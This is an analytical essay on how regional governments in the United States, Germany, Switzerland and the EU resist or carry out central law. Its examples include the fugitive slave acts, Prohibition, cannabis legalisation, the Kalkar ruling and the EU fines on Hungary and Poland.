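The Supreme Court first ruled on whether state officials have to give that help in a case about slavery. In 1837 Edward Prigg and others seized Margaret Morgan and her children in Pennsylvania and took them to Maryland without the certificate that Pennsylvania law required. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the court overturned Prigg's conviction, ruling that no state could obstruct an owner's constitutional right to recapture a fugitive. But Justice Joseph Story also wrote that the federal government could not oblige state officials to carry out the federal law on fugitives, so states could decline to help.

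The Supreme Court built the anti-commandeering rule in three modern cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a law that made states take ownership of low-level radioactive waste if they did not arrange its disposal. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to police. Congress had ordered local sheriffs and police chiefs to check handgun buyers' backgrounds, and the court ruled 5–4 that it could not. Both sides cited *Federalist 27*. Justice David Souter, dissenting, took Hamilton to mean that state officers must help if Congress tells them to. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that they only had a duty not to obstruct federal law.

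The sheriffs' victory in *Printz* did little to hinder background checks. Congress had always meant the sheriffs' role to be temporary, and in November 1998 the FBI opened a computerised national system for gun dealers to use. Bypassing the sheriffs was especially easy because the work consisted of looking people up in records.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The court held that Congress may ban such betting itself but may not order a state legislature to keep its own ban.

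The rule has limits. Federal law still overrides conflicting state law, state courts must hear many federal claims, and states may not stop federal officers from doing their work. Congress can also pay states to cooperate, as long as the terms leave them a real choice. In 2012 the court found that Congress had left states no real choice by threatening to withhold existing Medicaid funds from those that refused to expand the programme.

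Trevor Gardner argues that custom did more than legal doctrine to keep local police free of federal control. For most of American history, the federal government avoided even appearing to direct them, long before *Printz* barred it from giving them orders. In his view, cities that decline to help immigration officers are following that older custom.

### How a servant can resist

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009) argue in *Uncooperative Federalism* that states can defy the federal government while working for it, as well as by staying out of its programmes. They trace this power to three sources. The federal government depends on states to run its programmes and cannot realistically replace them. State officials deal with federal ones every day, so they know how to use the system to their advantage. They also answer to voters at home, who may dislike a federal policy and reward them for resisting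 it.

French mayors work in a centralised state and have less formal independence than American mayors. But according to research that Bulman-Pozen and Gerken cite, they have more influence, partly because the ministries in Paris need their cooperation.

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken therefore think that the anti-commandeering rule may weaken dissent, although most defenders of the states value it. A state forced to run a federal programme can bend it, delay it or show that another approach works better, while a state that refuses to run it loses those opportunities. They concede that a state running a federal programme has this freedom only as long as the federal government chooses to leave it alone.

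Their argument relies on the quiet under-enforcement that Tocqueville described. The more closely the central government could monitor the officials who carry out its laws, the more valuable the legal right to refuse would become. In the three conflicts that follow, states gained most of their leverage by withdrawing their help, as the rule entitles them to do.

### Fugitive slaves

The constitution required states to give up people who had escaped from slavery in another state. A 1793 law allowed an owner or hired slave-catcher to seize a suspected fugitive, bring the person before a federal judge or local magistrate, and obtain a certificate of removal. Federal judges were few and far apart, so in most places owners depended on local magistrates.

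Northern states responded with personal liberty laws. The early ones punished kidnapping and gave alleged fugitives some form of hearing, in some states before a jury. *Prigg* put many of these protections in doubt but also showed that states could more safely withhold their help. In 1843 Massachusetts barred its judges from hearing claims under the federal act, its officers from making arrests and its jails from holding fugitives. Pennsylvania passed a similar law in 1847.

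Congress bypassed the states with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which authorised federal commissioners to hear claims and issue warrants and certificates of removal. A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending a person to the South and five for letting them go. The accused could not testify. Marshals could order bystanders to join a chase, and anyone who helped a fugitive risked six months in prison and a fine of $1,000. The federal treasury paid for guards if an owner feared a rescue.

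The best-known case under the act began in May 1854, when officers arrested Anthony Burns in Boston. A crowd attacked the courthouse to free him, and a guard died. President Franklin Pierce sent in federal troops, and after the commissioner ruled for the owner, soldiers and militia marched Burns to the harbour past tens of thousands of people. Estimates of the cost of returning him vary widely, but a common one is $40,000, more than thirty times the $1,200 his owner had been willing to sell him for. Massachusetts passed a stronger personal liberty law the next year, and nobody was sent back from Boston again.

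The historian Stanley Campbell counted 191 people whom owners claimed before federal tribunals in the 1850s. The tribunals sent 157 of them back, or 82 per cent. The new federal process therefore usually worked once an owner had caught someone, but catching people was harder. Slaveholders reported about 1,000 escapes to the census in 1850 and about 800 in 1860. If those years were typical, there were some 9,000 escapes in the decade, and the tribunals returned fewer than one person for every fifty escapes. The true gap between escapes and returns was probably somewhat smaller, since many fugitives never left the South and owners recaptured others without a hearing.

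These figures also understate the act's harm. Thousands of Black northerners, including some who had lived in freedom for years, moved to Canada because the act put them in danger.

Slave states wanted a strong federal government to recover fugitive slaves, while free states insisted on their right not to help, the reverse of what later Americans might expect. When South Carolina left the union in December 1860, it complained at length in its declaration that northern states had refused to return fugitives. Their refusal protected some people from slavery but also helped to break up the federation.

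### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks from January 1920 and gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. Federal officials assumed that local police would do most of the enforcement. This seemed reasonable at first, since 33 states had already adopted some form of prohibition and a dozen more soon passed their own laws.

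The federal force was therefore small, with about 1,500 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,800 in 1930, when there was one for every 43,000 Americans. In 1925 the official in charge found only 280 men patrolling the Canadian and Mexican borders. Many of the staff were also unfit for the job. Until 1927 politicians could hand out the posts without civil service exams, and when the existing staff sat one, 59 per cent failed.

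New York withdrew its help in enforcing Prohibition in 1923 by repealing its own enforcement law. American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998) estimates that this left about 250 federal agents to do the work of 25,000 state and local officers. Governor Al Smith insisted that the state's police still had a duty to enforce the federal law, but few people believed him. The repeal probably had less effect than the loss of so many officers would normally have. One of its supporters claimed that 13,000 indictments under the state law had produced only 18 convictions, so New York's juries and courts had been refusing to cooperate well before its legislature did.

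Maryland was the sixth state to ratify the amendment but never passed an enforcement law, according to Baltimore magazine's *Prohibition in Baltimore and The Colorful Story of Undercover Agent Kitty Costello*. Time's *Political Notes* quotes Governor Albert Ritchie as opposing the federal act "as a State enforcement measure". A Georgia congressman called the state a traitor to the union. Although the state government opposed the act, Maryland police regularly tipped off federal agents and held offenders until the agents arrived.

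In 1929 President Herbert Hoover appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, to find out what had gone wrong. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) found that even states with strong support for the ban had come to treat it as a federal problem. Since New York's repeal, four more states had repealed or lost their enforcement laws. The commission also found no effective enforcement in the states that gave no help.

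Federal courts could not take the place of local ones. By 1930 they completed nearly eight times as many liquor prosecutions a year as there were federal prosecutions of all kinds pending in 1914. Prosecutors cleared the backlog by offering light sentences for guilty pleas. About 41 per cent of convictions nationwide led to prison, but in three crowded city districts only 4 to 6 per cent did. Bootleggers could therefore treat fines as a business expense.

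The commission considered and rejected a unified federal police force. The chapter *Plans Which Have Been Proposed Toward More Effective Enforcement* calls the political possibilities of a force that reached into every community "disquieting". The commission instead recommended 60 per cent more agents. A majority of the commissioners still opposed repealing the amendment, but the country repealed it in December 1933.

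The historian McGirr (2024) argues in *An Experiment in Federal Centralization* that Prohibition permanently increased the visibility and authority of the federal government, including through a growing FBI and a new Federal Bureau of Narcotics. So even when states defeat a federal law by refusing to help enforce it, the federal government can end up better equipped to enforce later laws.

### Cannabis

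The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest class of drugs, and made it a federal crime to grow, sell or possess it. States had similar laws, and their police enforced them. California departed from this approach in 1996, when its voters allowed patients to use cannabis on a doctor's recommendation.

In 2002 sheriff's deputies and federal agents visited the home of Diane Monson, a California patient with six cannabis plants. The deputies concluded that the plants were legal under state law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed them. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three. It held that Congress's power over interstate commerce covered even cannabis that patients grew at home for themselves.

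The federal government had won full legal authority over cannabis but lacked the staff to use it. State and local police made nearly 790,000 cannabis arrests in 2005, about 99 per cent of the national total. New York City alone has more than 30,000 police officers, while the Drug Enforcement Administration has about 4,600 special agents, who deal with every illegal drug and work in dozens of countries.

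Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to legalise recreational cannabis. The next year, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to leave most state-regulated businesses alone. In its memo, which Bulman-Pozen (2013) quotes in *Unbundling Federalism*, the department admitted that the federal government had "traditionally relied on states and local law enforcement agencies" to deal with cannabis. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew this policy in 2018, but no general crackdown followed. Since late 2014, Congress has also forbidden the department to spend money stopping states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws.

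Roughly half the states now allow recreational cannabis use, and legal sales total around $30 billion a year. The Reason Foundation's *How state reforms changed federal enforcement of marijuana prohibition* finds that federal enforcement changed dramatically while the statute stayed the same. Federal courts sentenced about 7,000 people for cannabis offences in 2012 and fewer than 1,000 in 2022. Lenient prosecutors only partly explain the fall, because many of the earlier cases involved smuggling from Mexico, which declined as Americans bought more cannabis from domestic growers.

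In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to finish moving cannabis to Schedule III, a less strictly controlled class that includes some prescription medicines. That change would not legalise the shops, because people may buy Schedule III drugs only on prescription. Selling cannabis for recreational use is still a federal crime in late 2026.

The dispute over Colorado's 2012 measure to legalise cannabis was national, not just between the state and Washington. Bulman-Pozen notes that the measure's supporters raised nearly $3.5 million, more than $3.2 million of it from outside Colorado. Some members of Congress wanted legalisation, and some federal drug officials opposed it. A national movement had found a state where it could win, and the state's control of its own police and criminal law gave that victory practical effect.

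### How much did refusal matter?

All three laws were unpopular where they failed, and two of them banned goods that were easy to hide and very profitable to sell. So the laws might have failed even if every state had helped enforce them.

Prohibition allows a rough test of whether state help made a federal law work, because some states did help. Virginia had been dry since the mid-1910s, and its well-funded enforcement department worked closely with federal agents. Arrests for drunkenness in Richmond still rose by more than a third in five years, and the commission could not call enforcement there reasonably effective. Kansas had banned alcohol for fifty years, yet federal surveyors rated enforcement in its second-largest city as plainly bad. Missouri passed a state law in 1923, but courts in St Louis carried out sentences in only 30 of the 670 liquor prosecutions of 1926.

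State help was therefore not enough to make Prohibition work in cities. The Wickersham Commission also blamed corruption, long borders, high profits and public opinion. The Commission was still probably right that the law could not work without state help. *Reexamining the Prohibition Amendment*, a review of a book by the historian Richard Hamm, reports his stronger conclusion that shared enforcement would have doomed the ban even in favourable conditions. That is hard to judge from Virginia and Kansas, because conditions in their cities were never favourable.

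Cannabis is better evidence that a state's refusal to enforce federal law matters in itself. Only about a quarter of Americans favoured full legalisation when California passed its medical law in 1996, although many more accepted medical use. Congress was unwilling to change the federal statute, but Californians did not need it to, because they could remove most of the enforcement by changing their own law. Public opinion explains why a state refuses, but control of the police allows that opinion to take effect before the rest of the country agrees.

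The three cases support the dependence version of the capacity claim in the limited sense that states weakened federal laws without threatening violence, and the federal government struggled to replace the work they withheld. That work differed from case to case. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, Congress could replace state magistrates with commissioners fairly easily, since a commissioner needed little more than a room and a warrant, but it could not easily replace the neighbours and local officers who knew where people were hiding.

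### Blocking a law and raising its price

A state blocks a federal law if the central government can't enforce it with any amount it could afford to spend. If the government can still enforce the law in places where it spends enough, the state has made enforcement more expensive. In these cases, states' refusal to help mostly made enforcement more expensive. Pierce could enforce the Fugitive Slave Act in Boston for $40,000 a person, but nobody could have paid that for thousands of fugitives. The act was still a serious threat to each of them, because the government could always choose to make an example of one.

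The cost of enforcing Prohibition can be estimated in the same way. A state police chief told the commission that his state alone needed 1,000 federal agents. If every state had needed as many, the federal force would have needed to be about seventeen times its 1930 size. At the existing cost per agent, this would have cost about $250 million a year, or roughly 8 per cent of the federal budget. The country could have afforded such a force, but Congress and the public did not want it. Madison likewise wrote of obstructions that the federal government would be unwilling to face, rather than ones it could never overcome.

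A law that the federal government can't fully enforce may still change how people behave. Later estimates suggest that Americans drank about a third as much alcohol in the first years of Prohibition as before it, and about two thirds as much by the end of the 1920s. Cannabis businesses have had trouble opening bank accounts, and a tax rule for drugs in the two strictest schedules has prevented them from deducting ordinary costs such as rent. States can make arrests rare, but they have much less control over financial penalties like these, which banks and tax offices can apply without local police.

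### Refusal against civil rights

Madison had admitted that states could also obstruct justified federal measures, and southern states did so for a century after the Civil War. In 1871 Congress passed a law against the Ku Klux Klan, which was terrorising Black citizens while local officials ignored the violence or joined in. Federal prosecutions under the act rose from 314 in 1871 to 1,304 in 1873, then fell to 25 by 1878, according to figures that Trevor Gardner cites. They fell partly because of the cost and partly because of the political bargain that ended Reconstruction. The federal government had used soldiers as its police and was no longer willing to keep them in the South.

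School desegregation also stalled without local enforcement. The Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954, but local officials assigned the pupils, and ten years later only about 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Federal troops had enforced integration at one school in Little Rock, but the government could not garrison every district in the South. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the government withhold federal money from segregated schools, and in 1965 Congress made far more of that money available. By the 1968–69 school year, with courts also issuing stricter orders, the share had risen to about a third. The same local boards still ran the schools, but they now stood to lose money they needed if they refused to desegregate.

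## Germany and Switzerland, where regions carry out central law

The German and Swiss constitutions require regional governments to carry out most central laws, an arrangement that political scientists call executive federalism. A German Land therefore breaks the law if it refuses to carry them out, a refusal that the anti-commandeering rule makes a right for American states.

### A German law from Berlin to the airport

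Germany's Residence Act governs which foreigners may live in the country and which must leave. The Bundestag, the elected parliament, passed the first version and sent it to the Bundesrat, where the governments of the sixteen Länder cast 69 votes. When the Bundesrat voted in March 2002, Brandenburg's ministers contradicted each other, but the Bundesrat's president counted Brandenburg as a yes, which gave the bill a bare majority. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down that December because a Land must cast all its votes the same way. The government then had to negotiate a compromise, which took effect in 2005.

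Once the act was in force, the Länder were responsible for carrying it out. Under Article 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, they execute federal laws in their own right unless the constitution provides otherwise. Each Land chooses which offices do this, usually in a city or county. A federal agency decides asylum claims, but if it rejects one and the person does not leave, the local immigration office arranges the deportation. The Max Planck Society's *A resilient rule of law* explains that this office usually asks the Land's police to help, and that the Federal Police take over only at the airport.

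In 2024 Germany deported about 20,000 people, while more than 30,000 planned deportations failed, most of them before the Federal Police became involved. Officers often could not find the person, or a travel document was missing. Few of the failures were acts of defiance.

Länder can also lawfully suspend deportations for up to three months on their own, but a longer halt requires the federal interior minister's agreement. Schleswig-Holstein suspended most deportations to Afghanistan in February 2017 and did not get that agreement.

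### Two ways of carrying out federal law

The Länder carry out most federal laws in their own right, under Article 84. They carry out a smaller group on federal commission, under Article 85, which gives the centre much more control. Durner's *Staatsrecht I* lists the federal powers in each case.

| | In the Land's own right (Article 84) | On federal commission (Article 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Land and local officials | Land and local officials |
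| What the centre may check | Whether they obey the law | Whether they obey the law and whether they decide sensibly |
| Whether it may give orders | Only if a federal statute allows it in particular cases, with the Bundesrat's consent | Yes, normally to the Land's ministry |
| Examples | Residence law, asylum benefits | Nuclear licensing, student grants |

Under Article 84, if the federal government thinks a Land is carrying out a federal law unlawfully, it can send delegates to the Land's authorities and demand a correction. If the Land refuses, the Bundesrat decides whether it has broken the law. The other Länder therefore judge the dispute first, although either side can then go to the Constitutional Court.

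The federal government could not easily do this work itself. Counting soldiers, it employs about one in ten of Germany's roughly 5.4 million public employees. The Länder employ about half and local governments about a third, with most of the rest in social insurance. The Länder also employ roughly four fifths of the police.

### The Bundesrat's share in lawmaking

The Länder's administrative work also gave them influence over federal laws. Until 2006, a federal law that told Land offices what procedures to follow generally needed the Bundesrat's consent. Most important laws did this, so the Bundesrat could veto more than half of all federal legislation. Wrase, in *Das Gesetzesinitiativrecht des Bundesrates im Kontext der politischen Mitwirkung der Länder*, describes this role as "compensation" for the loss of lawmaking powers that left the Länder with little beyond education and culture.

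A constitutional reform in 2006 reduced the share of federal laws needing the Länder's joint consent to about two fifths. In return, each Land gained or regained power over matters such as prisons and its own officials' pay.

The Land governments hold that influence as a group, so Bavaria can lose a vote in the Bundesrat and then have to carry out the law it opposed. The veto also comes from the constitution rather than directly from the Länder having their own officials, although it would have been hard to justify if the Länder had not been administering federal law.

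### The Kalkar ruling

Nuclear power provided the hardest test of federal orders. Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case* recounts that North Rhine-Westphalia had been licensing a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar since the 1970s, under a federal act that the Länder administered. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Land's Social Democratic government no longer wanted to approve the reactor and planned new safety studies. In 1988 the conservative-led federal government ordered the Land to rely on existing assessments instead, and the Land sued.

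The Constitutional Court ruled for the federal government in May 1990. It divided the Land's role into the power to decide what a licence should say and the power to deal with the applicant and sign the decision. The centre can take over the first power by instruction, but the second always stays with the Land. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *X. AG-Fall (Staatsorganisationsrecht)*, a Land cannot normally challenge an instruction for having unlawful content, because the centre is then misusing its own power rather than invading the Land's. The only exception is an order to do something utterly irresponsible.

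North Rhine-Westphalia thus lost all legal control over the substance of the licence, but the federal government still could not issue it without the Land's officials, who had to examine thousands of pages, question the operator and sign. In March 1991 the federal government abandoned the finished reactor, which had cost about 7 billion marks, and blamed the Land. The blame was partly an excuse, since breeder reactors were hard to justify while uranium was cheap. But years of delay had also made the project more expensive and its backers less willing to keep paying.

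Lower Saxony lost a similar case in 1991 over Konrad, a planned store for radioactive waste in an old iron mine. It had refused to put the plans on public display, and the court upheld the federal order to do so. The Land issued the permit in 2002, twenty years after the application. In both disputes the federal government won the right to decide, but the Land kept a good deal of control over the timing.

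The federal government later bypassed the Länder on motorways, which they had run on its behalf. A 2017 constitutional amendment allowed a federal company to take over the motorways in 2021, along with many of the Länder's staff. But the amendment needed a two-thirds majority in the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, and they agreed to it as part of a deal that gave them more than €9 billion a year in extra revenue.

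### Why Germany has never used federal coercion

Article 37 of the Basic Law lets the federal government take "necessary measures" against a Land that fails in its federal duties, if the Bundesrat agrees. No federal government has ever used it, so *Bundeszwang und Rededrang* (Rhades and Martini 2024) gives law students an invented case, in which a Land refuses to make a local authority apply the law on asylum benefits.

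Bauer's *Der Bundeszwang in der bundesstaatlichen Ordnung des Grundgesetzes* collects the measures that legal scholars think Article 37 allows. The federal government could withhold payments, do the neglected work itself or appoint a commissioner to exercise the Land's functions temporarily. It could not use the army, dissolve the Land's parliament or dismiss the Land's government. Article 37 also lets it give orders to the authorities of every Land. It would probably need their help, because it could not use soldiers and the Federal Police could not run a Land's schools and tax offices.

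The federal government would also have trouble finding out what was happening in the Länder. *Einzelfragen zu Art. 28 Abs. 3 und Art. 37 Abs. 2 Grundgesetz* (2024), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, concludes that the federal government has no general right to supervise them. Outside Articles 84 and 85 it has no special right to information either, so it mostly depends on what the Länder publish or choose to send.

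Bauer attributes the article's disuse mainly to history and culture. Governments remember that coercion against Prussia came shortly before the end of the German Confederation in 1866 and of the Weimar Republic in 1933. Since 1949 the federal and regional governments have preferred to negotiate or go to the Constitutional Court, and they accept its rulings.

The need for the other Länder's consent may matter as much. Under the constitution of 1871, a council of the member states had to approve coercion, and it never did. Under the Weimar constitution, the president could act alone and did so four times in fourteen years, though those years were far more violent. However, the German Confederation's assembly of member states did use coercion several times, mostly against smaller members. So a consent rule restrains the centre only when other Länder support the one being threatened or fear that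 they could be next.

Article 37 may soon face its first serious test. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist and in parts far-right party, won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, according to Humanistischer Pressedienst's *Bundeszwang gegen ein AfD-regiertes Bundesland?*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said his government would ensure that the Basic Law was enforced there. The federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, urged the Land's officials to object to any unlawful orders and pointed to Article 37, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Hubig und Frei bringen "Bundeszwang" gegen mögliche Rechtsverstöße einer künftigen Landesregierung* (2026). By 8 December the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund was the Land's premier and Merz was stressing cooperation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Merz gratuliert Siegmund und betont Bedeutung von Bund-Länder-Kooperation* (2026).

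Landau and colleagues value separate regional officials because they can obstruct an authoritarian central government. In Saxony-Anhalt, the federal government instead fears the regional government, which now commands the Land's police. Hubig's appeal relied on regional officials to restrain their own ministers.

### Swiss cantons and their police

Article 46 of the Swiss constitution requires the 26 cantons to carry out federal law, and requires the federal government to leave them as much room as possible in organising the work. The cantons also do nearly all the policing. They and their cities employ close to 20,000 officers, while the federal police office has about 1,000 staff, many of whom are not police officers.

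In the 1970s, worried about terrorism, the Swiss parliament approved a federal security police made up of cantonal officers whom the federal government could call up. Critics on the left feared it would be used against protesters, and others disliked the loss of cantonal control. On 3 December 1978, 56 per cent of voters rejected it. The cantons now lend one another officers for large events, and the federal army helps guard the World Economic Forum in Davos.

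The Swiss army of 1848 consisted of cantonal contingents, and cantons still had their own infantry units until an army reform abolished them in 2004, leaving no cantonal soldiers. Cantonal authority did not visibly decline afterwards, which is what the American, Canadian and Austrian cases would lead one to expect.

Because each canton organises how it carries out federal law, the same law can have different effects. Thomas Holzer, Gerald Schneider and Thomas Widmer studied Swiss asylum decisions from 1988 to 1996, when cantonal officials interviewed most applicants and a federal office decided. The federal government distributed applicants among the cantons by quota, so their chances should have been similar everywhere, but acceptance rates differed between cantons by more than the applicants' backgrounds could explain.

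The federal government has since taken over much of this work. In 2016 two thirds of voters approved a faster asylum procedure, and since 2019 federal asylum centres have handled most of it. Cantons still remove people whose claims fail, including those whom another European country must take back. Vaud and some other French-speaking cantons were long reluctant to carry out these transfers. Since 2016 the federal government has been able to withhold its payments for asylum seekers from a canton that does not carry them out.

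The Swiss federal government could also enforce land-planning law without planners of its own, by denying legal effect to new building zones. A federal act of 1979 required cantons to limit building land to about fifteen years' needs, but some, notably Valais, zoned far more. Swiss voters approved a stricter act in 2013, although 80 per cent of voters in Valais opposed it. In May 2019 the federal government barred five cantons, including Zurich and Geneva, from zoning new building land because they had not properly introduced a mandatory levy on landowners' gains.

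### Making the law and carrying it out

A region with its own officials can clearly influence how a law works, but it is more doubtful that having them also protects the region's power to make laws. The best evidence comes from *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019), which scores 22 policy fields in six federations for every decade from each federation's founding to 2010. It scores lawmaking and administration separately, from 1 (the centre alone controls the field) to 7 (the regions alone do).

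Switzerland began as one of the two most decentralised federations, along with the United States. Every change that Dardanelli and colleagues recorded in Swiss lawmaking since then favoured the centre. Administration also became more centralised, but less so. For most of this period the cantons had their own soldiers, police and officials, but these did not stop the shift.

The German figures are less useful for measuring loss over time, because the centre already held most lawmaking power in 1949. Germany started with lawmaking far more centralised than administration. It has since become somewhat more centralised overall, although several changes returned some power to the Länder.

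A comparison with the United States makes it hard to argue that the cantons' role in executing federal law slowed centralisation in Switzerland. American states have no general duty to execute federal law, yet lawmaking there also centralised heavily, with 89 per cent of recorded changes in that direction. Dardanelli and colleagues conclude that institutions affected the instruments of centralisation but had little effect on its direction or size. Executive federalism might even have made centralisation easier, since a canton gives up less by accepting a federal law if its own officials will apply it.

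Canada was the only one of the six federations to become less centralised. Most of its provinces hire federal police, but it is also the only one that Dardanelli and colleagues classify as multinational, and they had expected national identity to restrain the central government. This fits Levy's view that loyalty protects provinces better than administration does. But Canada is a single case, and its provinces also have large administrations.

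The scores measure how much autonomy each region has by itself, so they leave out what regions can do together. They exclude the Länder's votes in the Bundesrat and the Swiss cantons' right to force a national referendum. The cantons first used that right when eleven of them forced a vote on a federal tax package, which voters rejected in May 2004.

Swiss centralisation was also mostly lawful and voluntary. The centre can acquire a new power only through a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. If a federal safeguard is a rule that stops the centre from changing the division of powers alone, the Swiss safeguard held, even though the cantons lost much of the power it had once protected. The cantons' administrative capacity may have helped to keep the centre within the rules, but it did not make voters want to keep lawmaking in the cantons.

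### Central registers and online services

Both countries are now centralising parts of their administration. In September 2025, Swiss voters narrowly approved an electronic identity card issued by the federal government. Cantonal police forces keep separate databases that officers elsewhere often cannot search, and parliament has asked the government to draft a constitutional basis for federal rules on sharing them.

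Germany amended its constitution in 2017 so that a federal law could regulate online access to public services at every level of government. The resulting act required governments to put 575 kinds of service online by the end of 2022, but they missed the deadline for most of them. Länder and towns had bought incompatible software, and the federal government could not install a replacement in thousands of offices that it did not run. The federal government created a digital ministry in 2025.

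A German law of 2021 makes each resident's tax number a common identifier in about fifty public registers, so that one office can obtain records from another. Local offices still keep many of these registers, but they lose some leverage once other offices can read their files without asking.

The German federal government needs local and Land staff to act on the records it holds. At the end of 2024, its central register of foreigners listed about 220,000 people who were legally required to leave. Most had permission to stay for the time being, often because they were ill or had no passport. To deport any of the others, the federal government needed a local office to prepare the case and, usually, Land police to pick the person up.

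## The European Union's reliance on national enforcement and the growth of its agencies

The European Union depends on its members' officials even more than Germany's federal government depends on those of the Länder. The Union has no army or general police force. Its executive, the European Commission, employs about 32,000 people, roughly the number of police officers in New York City, for a population of some 450 million. National customs officers collect the Union's import duties, national ministries pay out its farm subsidies, and national border guards check travellers at its outer frontier. This arrangement resembles executive federalism in Germany and Switzerland, except that every member of the Union has its own army and may leave.

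Much of the enforcement happens in national courts. A person or company that thinks a national authority has broken Union law can sue it there, and the judge can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the law means. The Court answers the question, the national judge decides the case, and national officials carry out the judgment.

The Commission can also act against a government through the infringement procedure. It sends a letter of formal notice and then a legal opinion with a deadline, and finally takes the government to the Court of Justice. If the government loses and still doesn't comply, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it.

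### Hungary's asylum rules

Hungary fenced its border with Serbia in 2015. Over the next two years it restricted asylum claims almost entirely to two closed transit zones on that border, and its police began returning migrants without papers to the other side of the fence. The Commission sent a letter of formal notice in December 2015 but did not take the case to the Court of Justice until three years later.

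A Hungarian court got a result sooner by asking the Court of Justice about four asylum seekers in one of the zones. In May 2020 the Court answered that Hungary was detaining them unlawfully. Hungary closed the zones a week later and released about 300 people. But it then required most people to apply at one of its embassies, in Belgrade or Kyiv, before they could claim asylum, and the police continued to push people back over the border.

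The Commission won its own case against Hungary in December 2020. Hungary did not comply, so in 2022 the Commission asked the Court for a fine. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of delay. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-123/22* (2024) describes Hungary as "deliberately avoiding the application of a common EU policy as a whole". The lump sum was more than 191 times what the Commission had requested and the daily fine more than 61 times, according to the legal note *Case C-123/22 Comm'n v. Hung. (CJEU)*. Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024) reports that €900,000 of the daily fine was for the asylum system and €100,000 for deportations.

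Viktor Orbán's government refused to pay a fine for breaking EU asylum rules, so the Commission began deducting the money from Union funds due to Hungary, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary refuses to pay fines for breaking EU asylum rules* (2024) reported. The deductions collected the fine but did not change Hungary's asylum policy.

In the spring of 2026 Hungarian voters replaced Orbán's government with one led by Péter Magyar. He had promised to repair relations with Brussels, but he did not change the asylum rules at once. In July he asked the EU to refund the fines over those rules (Euronews, *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*, 2026). His government wanted to settle the matter by the end of the year (Sereg, *Miért fizet az állam napi egymillió eurós bírságot?*, 2026), but on 2 December it was still only hopeful of a deal (Euronews, *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift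 EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026). By then the fines had reached about €1.1 billion, counting from the day of the judgment.

### From fines to withheld funds

Poland had already shown that a daily fine could do little. In July 2021 the Court of Justice told it to suspend a new chamber of its supreme court that could punish judges for their rulings. When Poland did not, the Court imposed a fine of €1 million a day that October. Poland changed the law in June 2022 but still refused to pay, the Court halved the fine in April 2023, and the Commission deducted what Poland owed (Euronews, 2025). Poland sued to recover €320.2 million of it and lost in *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025). In January 2026 the Court of Justice also upheld deductions of about €68.5 million in a separate dispute over a Polish coal mine (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

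The Commission had more success by withholding billions of euros in Covid recovery funds from Poland. Poland replaced the chamber with another that critics also distrusted, and the Commission continued to withhold most of the money, so Courthouse News's report that Poland "gave in" is only partly true. In February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk's pro-European government took office, the Commission cleared the way for payments of up to €137 billion. It based this decision largely on Tusk's plans, since the president could still veto his judicial reforms.

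A 2020 law also allows a qualified majority of governments to suspend payments to a member if breaches of the rule of law there put the Union's money at risk. They used it in December 2022 to freeze €6.3 billion for Hungary, and the Commission withheld more under other rules. In May 2026, after meeting Magyar, the Commission's president said that the Union would release €16.4 billion, according to Pro TV's *Ungaria aderă la Parchetul European. Mesajul Comisiei Europene* (2026). News.at's *Ungarn tritt EU-Staatsanwaltschaft bei* (2026) reported that finance ministers cleared €10 billion for Hungary in July.

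The €16.4 billion equals about 45 years of Hungary's daily fines, so withholding funds puts far more pressure on a government than fining it. But neither Orbán nor Poland's previous government gave way completely, and the Commission released most of the money only after voters had replaced them. The threat of withholding funds would also be much weaker against a rich member such as the Netherlands, which pays more into the budget than it receives.

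### Why the Commission brings fewer cases

Most disputes never lead to fines, and the Commission now opens far fewer than it used to. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, found that letters of formal notice rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell by 67 per cent to 643 in 2018. Referrals to the Court of Justice fell by 87 per cent, from 259 in 2004 to 34 in 2016. Ten countries joined the Union in 2004, and complaints to the Commission later reached record levels, so one would have expected more cases.

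Kelemen and Pavone attribute the fall in enforcement to forbearance, meaning that the Commission could have enforced the law but chose not to. The Commission needs national governments to support the laws it proposes. After José Manuel Barroso became its president in 2004, national leaders kept confronting him at summits about cases his officials had opened without telling him. From 2008, the Commission's departments had to go through EU Pilot, a private dialogue with the government concerned, before opening most cases. Career officials overwhelmingly opposed this, and many put less work into building cases because they expected the Commission to drop them after the dialogue.

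In 2014 the Commission instead attributed the decline to EU Pilot, which it said settled disputes before they became formal cases. Some political scientists agree that the dialogue helped, especially with unintended breaches. Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether the Commission has relaxed its control at all. Condinanzi coordinates the Italian government's office for resolving infringement cases, so he knows these negotiations well, but from the side of a government that the Commission polices.

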